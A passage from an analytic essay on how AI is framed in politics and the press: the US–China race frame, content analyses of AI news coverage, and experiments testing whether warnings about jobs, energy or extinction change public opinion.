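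Sheehan objects that the evidence contradicts the claim that regulating AI makes a country lose the race. He writes that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for the past four years and largely caught up in that time. Its 2023 rules delayed some companies by months and drove others out of generative AI, but capital, talent and computing power mattered more. He also credits China's narrow rules, which officials revise quickly.

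The distillation dispute weakens this example. If the American agencies are right, Chinese companies caught up partly by learning from American models, and a leader has nobody to copy. China's experience shows that a follower can regulate and still gain ground, but it doesn't show that a leader can regulate and stay ahead. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). If he is right, America could adopt some rules and still stay ahead.

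The frame is also hard to test, because people use it to argue for speed no matter which country is ahead. Politicians who think America is behind say it must catch up, and Trump cancelled the May order because America was ahead.

Critics' main fear is that talk of a race can start one. Suppose that two countries each choose between developing AI carefully and rushing. If both are careful, each gets a benefit of 4. If both rush, each gets 2. If only one rushes, it gets 3, because it wins the lead but has a more dangerous technology, and the careful one gets 0. Each country would rather be careful if the other is. If a country thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*, its average benefit is 4*p* from being careful and 2 + *p* from rushing, so being careful is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Speeches that lower *p* from 0.7 to 0.6 in both countries would make both rush,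 even if nothing else changed.

If rushing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. The race frame is a fair description in that case, and only an agreement that each side can check would help. The disagreement is largely about what the winner gets. Military uses of AI look more like the second case, since a lead in finding software flaws is valuable to whoever has it. Superintelligence looks like the first case if MIRI is right, because a country that built it alone would be destroyed along with its rival.

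Chinese officials say they reject the race framing. At the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' press conference on 5 June 2026, Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry". Three months later, the commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures. This could be the start of the feared spiral or the behaviour of a government that had been racing all along.

### Whether race wording changes opinion

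In the climate experiment, "race" conveyed less urgency than "war", but nobody in it was racing another country. The GovAI experiment is closer to the point. Zhang and Dafoe told everyone that an arms race was beginning between America and China. Some participants then also read a short news article with one of three messages:

- **Nationalist:** a security official said that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
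- **Risk of war:** Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- **Common humanity:** the same warning, with Stephen Hawking calling for AI that serves all people.

Participants then rated two statements, one supporting more spending on military AI and one supporting cooperation with China even if it meant giving up some American advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. Musk's warning lowered agreement with military spending by 27%, and the other messages made little difference.

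The control group also read about the arms race, so the experiment can't show the effect of the race frame itself, only that adding a nationalist message made no difference. The Musk result is also uncertain. Hawking's article carried a similar warning and had no such effect, and with three messages and two statements, at least one significant result would appear by chance about one time in four.

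Public support for AI weapons seems to depend more on what rivals do than on slogans. In a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had already developed them, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. The second question changes the assumed facts, so the shift is not a framing effect, but it suggests why claims about a rival's progress can be persuasive even when they are wrong.

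Poll results on the AI race depend heavily on how the question is asked. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and calls this a "resounding yes" to the White House's view. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults, 43% thought it extremely or very important that America lead, and 34% thought it somewhat important. Someone who answers "somewhat" might choose 6 out of 10. Pew also found that 36% thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought America was, although the White House says America leads.

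Wanting their country to lead in AI does not make most people oppose rules. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 voters, most of whom preferred stricter rules even when told that America might lose its lead to China. In a survey by the same firm a year earlier, most voters wanted to keep that lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries that asked participants to choose between packages of regulation with randomly varied features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones.

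The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that had already campaigned against pre-emption, commissioned the largest survey on the subject, a poll of almost 6,200 Americans (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). The institute says it tried to word the questions neutrally. In the poll, 62% of voters agreed that states should be free to regulate AI at work and at home.

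The survey also tested a quotation from David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, without naming him. In it, Sacks said that America must "do everything we can to help our companies win" by cutting red tape and building infrastructure. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are sceptical of acceleration, but 35% of voters agreed with the quotation, 21% disagreed, and the largest group did neither. A quotation about the "working man" from Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of AI, got 44% agreement. The two quotations differ in almost every respect, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the race frame.

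The survey included an experiment in which each participant heard about a candidate with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Candidates who wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children gained support in both parties. Republican candidates who backed limits on state AI laws lost support in the states where Trump did best, but Republican voters in strongly Democratic states favoured them. Those voters' support contradicts Toscano and Stone's claim that no pro-AI position helps a politician.

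People often predict their own votes badly, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge. The experiment also described pre-emption as limiting state regulation and did not mention competition with China, the main argument politicians give for pre-emption. A better test would add one sentence about the race with China to half of the descriptions and compare the answers.

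## How often news coverage presents AI as an invader

Politicians and campaigners have described AI development as a race against China and AI itself as an alien mind, but most people read about AI in ordinary news stories. Researchers who systematically count themes or wording in these stories, a method called content analysis, have found results that suggest newspapers seldom present AI as an invader, although hardly any of them were looking for this portrayal.

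Early coverage of AI was mostly favourable. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) cites two earlier studies that disagree about the trend. Chuan and colleagues found that coverage in American newspapers grew more negative from 2009 to 2018. Korneeva and colleagues, who studied a larger sample of British and American news from 1980 to 2020, found that it grew more positive. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by American news sources between 2012 and 2020 for descriptions of AI as a competition, killer robots, the end of work or an economic gold rush. Only 3,207 (2.6%) of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI used any of these four descriptions. Many of the others reported what AI companies were doing.

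Competition was the most common of the four, with 1,702 uses, compared with 688 for the end of work. Imbrie and colleagues counted any article in which "AI" appeared close to a term such as "arms race", "battle" or "strategic advantage", so the total includes rivalry between companies as well as the race with China. Three services that distribute press releases account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, and many of those probably came from firms promoting their own products. The search could also miss relevant articles, such as a long report on China's ambitions that never used one of the listed terms close to "AI".

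### The harms that newspapers report

Later researchers could have a language model read each article instead of searching for phrases. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o model listed the harms that each article attributed to AI and sorted them into categories. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles:

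| Harm | Share of the articles that mention a harm |
|---|---|
| Harm to society | 50.6% |
| – economic harm, such as lost jobs | 25.3% |
| – deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Breaches of law and rights, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Harm to people's thinking and emotions, such as over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Dangerous or abusive content | 8.3% |
| Threats to human existence | 7.2% |
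| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

An article can appear in several rows. The row on threats to human existence covers extinction, loss of control over AI and AI whose aims conflict with people's, so it is the closest to an invasion by machines. It contains about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of those collected. The figure is rough because GPT-4o put about 15% of a test batch of harms in a clearly wrong category.

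Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into a different set of categories. They drew on the same database for the same months, so much of the material is the same and their results are not independent confirmation. Newspapers in Britain, Australia, India and Israel most often mentioned harm from malicious use of AI, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, which appeared in about 35% to 39% of the articles. Those in the United States and South Africa most often mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm.

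Hostile purposes are common in AI news, but they usually belong to people. In stories about the cloning of Joe Biden's voice to interfere in an election, the villain was the person who did it, and AI was the weapon. Such stories give readers more reason to want the culprit caught, or the tool made harder to misuse, than to want AI kept out.

Allaham and colleagues grouped American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets from left to right. Malicious use appeared in 43% of the articles about harm in right-biased outlets and 36% of those in left-biased ones. Right-biased outlets wrote about governments using AI to push a leftist agenda, and left-biased outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. In both cases the threat came from political opponents at home. Someone who fears that the government will make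 AI "woke" has a reason to resist government control of AI, even if they find the technology alarming.

When writing about unsafe AI, left-biased outlets tended to describe chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-biased outlets described a loss of control over civilisation, or extinction. The researchers picked these out as examples and did not count them. The 27-country study found threats to human existence in 9.1% of the articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones. That gap is too small to treat extinction as a distinctly right-wing topic. The American comparison also rests on only about 460 articles from right-biased outlets.

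Because of paywalls and dead links, the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had found for the six-country collection and 26% for the 27-country collection. Subscription newspapers, which print many of the longer pieces about AI, may have treated the risks differently.

### "Human-like" AI and the alien in the headlines

Graves-Sandriman studied how 240 British articles from March to December 2023 framed generative AI, which produces text and images. She listed words for each theme, searched every article for them and checked each match in context. Words that presented AI as revolutionary appeared in 63.8% of the articles, and words that presented it as human-like appeared in 14.6%.

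In these articles, "human-like" mostly explained how a chatbot holds a conversation. One report, for example, described Meta's assistant as something people could talk to "like a person". The term makes AI seem familiar, whereas presenting it as an invader means treating it as an outsider. However, Graves-Sandriman links the term to worries about machines replacing people.

She also found that the two main concerns in the British articles were misinformation and a threat to human existence. Extinction was more prominent in them than in the 27-country collection, most likely because of their date, as the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay both appeared in 2023. The articles often paired dangers with benefits, and one headline read "ChatGPT brings risks along with any rewards". Amsalem and Zoizner found only small framing effects when people saw competing frames together, as readers of such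 articles did.

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, come closest to measuring the image of AI as an outsider. They give the example of Harari's 2023 remark that people had "encountered an alien intelligence, here on Earth", and make the familiar objection that people built AI and are responsible for it. To see how far newspapers encouraged this view, they scored 1,682 headlines for "AI anxiety". These came from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany), in the six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the six months after.

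The number of AI headlines rose from 273 to 1,409. Average anxiety rose by 10.6% overall, but it fell by 6.8% in the national newspapers and rose by 61.4% in the regional ones, which had started from a lower level. Sanguinetti and Palomo think newspapers that suddenly took up the subject covered it less carefully. *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish regional paper that had followed AI for longer, had the lowest anxiety score of the ten newspapers, and many of its stories were about named local people and places. The regional figures are uncertain because some of these newspapers had printed very few AI headlines before ChatGPT.

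A headline could score highly without mentioning or suggesting an alien. The score combines nine features. Some fit the idea of an alien, such as using a verb for AI that normally describes a person, or mentioning that AI could escape human control. Others are common ways to attract clicks, including questions, pronouns, the future tense and easy words. The invented headline "Which chatbot will plan your best holiday?" would gain points for all four, though it isn't frightening.

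The nine features also don't vary together consistently. They scored 0.59 on a standard measure of this, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The average score began to fall in March 2023, the month of the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay. That timing is odd if the score tracks fear of an uncontrollable machine, though cheerful stories about chatbots may have outnumbered the warnings. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones even after ChatGPT appeared.

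### Which readers hear about takeover and rivalry

Some of these themes depend on where people read about AI. In *Reframing Datafication*, Paganoni and Becerra (2026) compared 836 English-language and 826 Spanish-language articles about big data and AI published between 2019 and 2024. A contrast between AI and humans, including the possibility that AI wipes people out, was about equally common in both languages. Rivalry between the United States and China was a distinct topic only in English, where reporters wrote of an "arms race" and a "Cold War 2.0". Spanish-language newspapers paid more attention to European regulation.

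Paganoni and Becerra also noticed a change of imagery. Writers used to describe big data with images from nature, such as a "flood" or a "deluge", as writers on immigration do. When they wrote about AI, they compared it to human minds and feelings instead. Something with a mind can have a purpose, so the newer imagery makes it easier to present AI as an enemy.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used a much larger collection of 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts, mostly from 2018 to 2023 or 2024. Their software grouped words that occur in similar contexts, and the researchers then named the groups. Among the groups they print, "Existential Risk", with words such as "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out", comes from Twitter, "China Rising" comes from newspapers, and "Job Replacement" appears in both. Newspapers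 focused relatively more on products such as smart home devices, and Twitter on social issues. Talk of a takeover may therefore have been more common on social media than in newspapers. But the newspapers also produced a group of words about doomsday and campaigns against autonomous weapons, and a list of groups does not show how often people read about each one.

### The public's own metaphors

If people commonly thought of AI as an invader, some should say so unprompted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups, none of which was an invader or an alien. The largest groups were a tool and a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%), and an assistant and a robot (8% each).

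A few groups of answers come close to describing AI as an invader. Some people in the "robot" group mentioned the Terminator. About 2% compared AI to a living thing that grows, possibly beyond human control. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called it a thief, usually because it copied artists' work or took jobs. "Thief" was the only group whose wording was cold on average, and people who chose it trusted AI less. Over the period, answers that made AI sound human became 34% more common, and the answers grew warmer. Most of these human comparisons were friendly, with more people describing AI as a teacher, a friend or an assistant.

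Cheng and colleagues asked people for the best metaphor for how AI works, which pushed them towards harmless answers. Someone can think that AI works like a search engine and still fear where it will lead. About one answer in ten fitted none of the groups, and a few of those may have compared AI to aliens. Still, if hardly anyone volunteers an image, most people probably don't already have it in mind. An experiment that describes AI as an invader is therefore more likely to give its readers a new idea than one that describes immigrants that way.

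### What the counts miss

None of these researchers checked for the five features of an invasion frame. They counted harms, topics, tones and selected words, which can all miss a threatened "we" or a call to keep something out. Sanguinetti and Palomo say that metaphors remain to be studied. Imbrie and colleagues came closest to counting a remedy, because their search for killer robots included articles with "ban" or "prohibition" near "AI". The other researchers did not record whether an article favoured a ban, safety testing or faster development.

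The results also depend on what researchers count. Scoring headlines can exaggerate alarm, because headline writers want clicks and the article underneath may be much calmer. Counting every article that mentions a harm treats a passing remark like a main theme. A report on hospital software that mentions extinction once, in its last paragraph, counts as much as an essay on how AI will kill everyone. The counts also don't adjust for audience size, so an article that millions of people read weighs the same as one that hardly anybody opened.

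Averages over several years also hide peaks. Suppose a newspaper prints 1,000 articles on AI in a year and 30 (3%) are about a takeover. If 20 of the 30 appear in a week when the newspaper prints 40 articles on AI, they make up half of that week's coverage. Something similar happened in American outlets, which used the killer robots frame almost as often as the competition frame in 2015, when campaigners against autonomous weapons were especially active. By 2020, killer robots was the rarest of the four frames, at 0.2% of articles on AI.

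Such a peak could affect opinion more than the yearly average suggests, especially if few replies appear at the same time. None of the collections runs past October 2024, so they can't show how newspapers covered the warnings of September 2026.

### Jobs, control and the rival country

The table compares the three kinds of AI story that come closest to the invasion frame, as they appear in the articles these studies examined and in the debates behind them.

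| | AI takes jobs | AI takes over | A rival takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Machines, which employers bring in | AI itself | Usually China |
| Boundary | The workplace | Human control | Limits on access to technology |
| Hostile purpose | No | Sometimes, though often only a loss of control | Implied by "arms race" or "Cold War" |
| Threatened "we" | Workers | Humanity | The nation |
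| Remedy | Retraining, or limits on use at work | A pause, or stricter control | Building faster and holding the rival back |
| How common | 25% of articles that mention a harm, counting all economic harm | 7% of articles that mention a harm | 1.3% of American articles on AI in 2020, counting rivalry between firms |

The last figure is not comparable with the other two. Imbrie and colleagues searched all articles on AI for set phrases, while GPT-4o assessed the content of articles it had already found to mention a harm.

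The most literal invasion image in these studies comes from a story about jobs. Imbrie and colleagues quote a *New York Times* article on the old fear of "armies of hyper-efficient robots invading offices and factories". The reporter brought up the image only to argue that machines might replace bosses too. Invasion language can therefore turn up in a story that a researcher classifies under employment. But employers choose to install the machines, and workers can bargain with employers. In 2023 Hollywood's actors and writers went on strike partly because studios wanted to use AI. Limits on how a studio may use AI are a form of responsible development.

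In stories about a takeover, the outsider is clearest and "we" includes the most people, but these stories do not necessarily lead readers to support restriction. Anthis and colleagues point out that people may repeat only the first half of a warning such as "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation", which may excite investors and speed up development. Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said Yudkowsky's warnings played a critical part in the decision to start the company. They consider this mechanism plausible but did not measure how often it happens.

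The rival in the third kind of story depends on the reader. In English-language news it is usually China, and the companies in danger of losing are American. Deepak, a data scientist interviewed by Anthis and colleagues, recalled how Britain had ruined India's textile industry by buying cheap cotton there, processing it at home and selling it back. He feared that a few companies or countries could use AI to manipulate the whole world in the same way, and he mentioned how much people already depend on Microsoft and Google. The foreign powers he feared therefore include companies that American politicians want to help win the race.

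## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Counting themes in news stories shows what readers come across, but an experiment is needed to test whether a story changes their minds. Since 2020, researchers have tested messages about AI's dangers in general and about particular ones, such as lost jobs, electricity use and human extinction. Most of these messages differ from the texts they are compared with in their claims as well as their wording, so the results show more about the effects of arguments than of metaphors.

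### "Pandora's box" in 2020

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested two common stories about AI on 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT launched. Everyone read a short definition of AI that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves". One group also read that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems" (the "social progress" sentence). Another read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" sentence). A third read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

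Participants then said how far they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three answers into a score from 0 (against AI) to 4 (for it). The "progress" group averaged 2.59, the group with no sentence 2.50 and the "Pandora" group 2.41. Only the difference between the "progress" and "Pandora" groups was statistically significant, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.17. The "Pandora" group scored about 0.1 standard deviations below the group with no sentence. That is close to the average effect of metaphors in politics, but this experiment had at best a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, close to the 2.50 for those who read neither.

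Some participants also saw pictures of voice assistants, friendly household robots or murderous film machines such as the Terminator. The pictures made no reliable difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film machines with the "Pandora" sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants with the "progress" sentence. This gap is about half a standard deviation, but the true effect is probably much smaller. The gap is the widest among sixteen combinations, each with only about 120 people, and chance alone would typically put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest of sixteen such groups. Still, it makes sense that a vague warning is more frightening with the Terminator beside it.

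### Speeches about lost jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, wanted to know why AI had not divided political parties as trade and immigration have. In October and November 2024 they ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most participants read one of three invented speeches by a politician:

- **Pessimistic:** AI and automation will destroy jobs, lower wages and enrich "tech tycoons", so the politician will protect workers.
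- **Optimistic:** they will raise productivity and create jobs, so the politician will promote them.
- **Balanced:** their effects are uncertain, so the politician will do both.

Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, an effect size of about 0.14. The balanced speech raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic speech had its largest effect in Italy, at 10.8 points, and its smallest in Germany, where the rise of 2.7 points could be due to chance. People who read the pessimistic speech were also 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view, though the speech had just made that argument. They were no more likely than others to expect to lose their own jobs.

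Participants who wanted politicians to act did not necessarily want any particular measure. Participants could tick any number of nine policies, and all three speeches, even the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts. Perhaps reading any speech about AI made people more willing to tick boxes. A tax on robots was an exception, with more support among readers of the pessimistic speech than among readers of the optimistic one.

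Battiston and colleagues also offered participants three real Change.org petitions, one to match each speech. Of those who read no speech, 45% said they would sign one. The optimistic and balanced speeches lowered this share by 3 to 3.5 percentage points. The pessimistic speech made no reliable difference, which fits the general finding that messages change beliefs more than intentions. The researchers conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but their results support this for the optimistic and balanced speeches, not the pessimistic one. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the speeches, so it is unknown whether the speeches changed what people did.

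Older people may be an exception. Participants over 65 were 6.7 percentage points more likely to agree to sign a petition after the pessimistic speech than without it, and all of that increase was for the pessimistic petition. But the researchers looked at about a dozen such subgroups, so one or two striking results could easily be due to chance.

A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the participants about two months later found no remaining difference between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, which gave people other things to think about. A single speech evidently had no lasting effect, but the experiment did not test a campaign that repeated it for years.

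The researchers think the results help explain why politicians said so little about AI. The speeches mostly weakened existing opinions. The pessimistic one, for example, raised concern about jobs mainly among optimists. Because this brings voters' views closer together, a party that hopes to gain by dividing them has little reason to raise the subject.

### Electricity and the environment

The danger tested in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) is AI's electricity use, which has nothing alien about it. The researchers divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could greatly cut energy use and emissions from buildings. Two others read that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries, and that adding AI to every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. The fifth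 group read nothing. The texts named either a scientist or a journalist as the source, which hardly affected the results.

Participants answered on scales from −100 to +100. The group that read nothing averaged 8.5 when asked whether AI would be good for the environment. The negative text lowered that average by 29.4 points, and the positive text raised it by 20.5. Policy opinions changed much less. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies averaged 41.7 without a text, and the negative text raised it by only 5.4 points. The reported significance test implies an effect size of about 0.1 for that change. If answers to the environment question varied about as much, the negative text's effect on belief was about 0.6.

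The two texts report different facts, so these are not, strictly speaking, framing effects. Someone who learns that AI might use as much electricity as a country has good reason to change their mind about its effect on the environment. They might still think the remedy is cleaner power stations, which would explain why support for rules on AI companies rose so little.

The negative text was only about energy, but it also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points. It lowered their plans to use chatbots by 9.3 points, a larger shift than the one in support for regulation, even though intentions usually hardly change. It did not reliably change whether they preferred AI-enabled thermostats and fridges to ordinary ones, probably because it discussed ChatGPT and Google searches and readers applied it to those products. The positive text, which was about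 buildings, made people keener on AI thermostats and raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. A warning that names a product may therefore affect what people do with it, while a warning about machines in general gives them nothing obvious to stop using.

### Warnings of catastrophe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans about AI before and after they read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One passage warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. After reading, participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers report Bayes factors, which show how many times better one hypothesis explains the data than another. For views of AI's effect on society, the hypothesis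 that reading the articles changed people's opinions explained the data about 147,000 times better than the hypothesis of no change. For confidence in safety testing, it did so 37 times better.

However, the articles did not make people hold AI developers more responsible for harm. The data were also inconclusive about whether readers had become more worried about humans losing control of AI, even though every article they read was about catastrophe.

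The drop in confidence in safety testing is less certain than the Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the articles, and everyone got the same questions in the same order. If the later questions were harder to answer optimistically, measured confidence would have fallen even if the articles had no effect. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so the shift in those answers is more reliable.

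Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued before a live audience at Harvard in March 2026 that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, and the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents chose the same band both times.

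People new to the subject changed their minds most often. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. These groups are very small, but an argument plausibly has the most effect on people who have not heard it before.

This audience was also unusual. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before it began their average estimate was already about three times the average that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. The survey of the audience had no comparison group, and some people may have agreed out of politeness, although their answers were anonymous. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93% before the event to 96% after it. Neither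 this survey nor the one by Hou and colleagues asked whether governments should ban anything.

### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

After the pause letter of March 2023, many critics complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance. The journal *Nature* agreed in an editorial that June, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

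The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports their three experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total and whose plans they published in advance. People read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

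Worry about one danger from AI therefore does not seem to reduce worry about another. The electricity experiment supports this, since a warning about energy made people more pessimistic about AI in general. But critics can reply that they were talking about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time, and an experiment on readers can't answer that. The count of news stories from 27 countries offers a partial answer, because far more of them mentioned breaches of law and rights than threats to human existence. Editors were evidently not neglecting present harms, though the count doesn't show whether legislators were.

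### When only the words change

The main part of the experiment by Hou and colleagues comes closest to testing a metaphor. They gave 718 people seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Half read versions with human-like wording, and the rest read plainer versions with the same content. In one article, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the large models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

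Invasion language suggests that AI has a hostile purpose, which readers will find easier to believe if they think that AI makes decisions.

The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured thirteen opinions, including who is responsible for AI's harms, whether people might lose control of it and whether it will replace workers. With both kinds of AI combined, the data favoured "no effect" for twelve of them and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI would match human teachers. Most of the questions were about beliefs, and an experiment of this size would probably have detected the average effect that metaphorical words had on beliefs in the pooled political experiments. It would probably have missed the much smaller average effect across all outcomes in those experiments.

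The result may not apply to stranger images. People already say that computers "think" or "know" things, so most readers probably did not notice the wording. Readers are more likely to notice "an alien civilisation", which also has associations that "think" does not.

### Advice to campaigners

Campaigners who want rules for AI need wording before all the experiments are done, and several organisations already advise them on it. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the American non-profit FrameWorks Institute, recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't aware or conscious as people are. It also suggests describing the people who build and run AI, and saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases.

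FrameWorks's approach is almost the opposite of an invasion frame. The institute argues that the public already sees AI and humankind as opponents, and that this view obscures the role of the people who design AI and choose how to use it. In its focus groups, people who had said that AI might one day take over seemed reassured when told that it has no consciousness. The institute counts this as a success because, with "existential fears pushed to the background", people can concentrate on what they can control.

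Part of this advice assumes that one worry crowds out another, an effect Hoes and Gilardi did not find. The reassurance is also a poor answer to MIRI's argument for extinction risk, which does not depend on AI being conscious or having feelings. FrameWorks admits that its definition leaves out a lot, and what it omits matters more now that AI systems increasingly act on their own.

The recommended wording is based partly on three surveys of 7,867 American adults in total. Participants read one of 32 short texts or none. The FrameWorks Institute dates the surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, but it also says that group discussions in August 2023 helped it choose some of the texts, so at least one survey probably took place later. Two texts about the people behind AI lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4% and 6%. A text that linked the "echo" to the interests of powerful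 people raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 6.5%.

These effects are small, and with 32 texts and several outcomes, some would reach statistical significance by chance. The results FrameWorks published to support its advice also cover only beliefs, although the surveys asked about policies too, including letting people sue AI companies and requiring audits of their data. Campaigners would surely have wanted to know if one of the texts clearly raised support for these policies, so most likely none did.

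In Britain, UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* gives bolder advice. It draws on a survey of more than 2,700 adults in December 2025 and on focus groups. Its most striking claim is that reining in billionaire tech power is the only frame that unites supporters of the left-wing Green Party and the right-wing populist party Reform UK. The survey asked whether people would rather "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or support business and engineers to drive growth:

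| Would vote for | Rein in billionaires | Support business |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Reform | 55% | 34% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% |

This was not an experiment, because everybody chose between the same two phrases. The answers show which phrase people prefer, but not whether it changes anyone's mind about AI. The question as the report words it doesn't mention AI. The word "only" is also doubtful, because the survey found that 85% of people wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, so a plain call for stronger laws must appeal to many Green and Reform voters too.

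The frame does cast a small group of very rich men as outsiders, and in Britain they are also foreigners. AI companies in general had a net favourability rating of −24, and "US AI technology companies" scored −33. But a government can summon, tax or fine these men, so the natural remedy is rules for companies. The report advises campaigners never to speak as if AI itself were acting, for much the same reason that critics dislike calling it an alien.

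They also played five recorded messages to the survey's participants, who turned a dial between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each moment. The message about keeping AI under human control in the long term did worst on the dial, starting at 53.9 when the others started above 61. People in the focus groups dismissed the subject as "scaremongering" or said someone could just pull the plug out. But listeners rated the long-term message higher when they had time to think, and a cheerful message about innovation and growth got the lowest overall score, 67.1. A demand for consent and payment when AI companies use people's creative work scored highest, at 75.4.

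The paper concludes that messages work best when they name who is to blame, what harm they cause and what to do about it. That may be right, but each of the five messages was about a different policy, and people may care more about artists' pay than about the distant future. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same policy with and without a named culprit.

They also advise against talk of journeys, races and war, partly because the public doesn't think in those terms. When the survey asked people to explain AI to a friend, about 24% of the answers used images of brains and bodies, 22% used images of machines, and about 11% drew on myth or science fiction, such as the Terminator. Only 2.3% used images of war. They recommend that campaigners use building metaphors instead, such as foundations and blueprints. But only 0.4% of the answers used building images, so by this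 test building is a worse metaphor than the ones it would replace.

In one of the report's comparisons, a more invasion-like argument for regulation, which warned of a "takeover", did slightly better among the most populist groups than an argument about wealth. These groups also used the most science-fiction imagery, so the warning probably suited ideas they already had.

### Worry, rules and bans

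| Source | What people read or heard | Worry and belief | Support for policy | Own plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | A sentence of warning, against none | Not asked | About 0.1 standard deviations less support for AI, not significant | Not asked |
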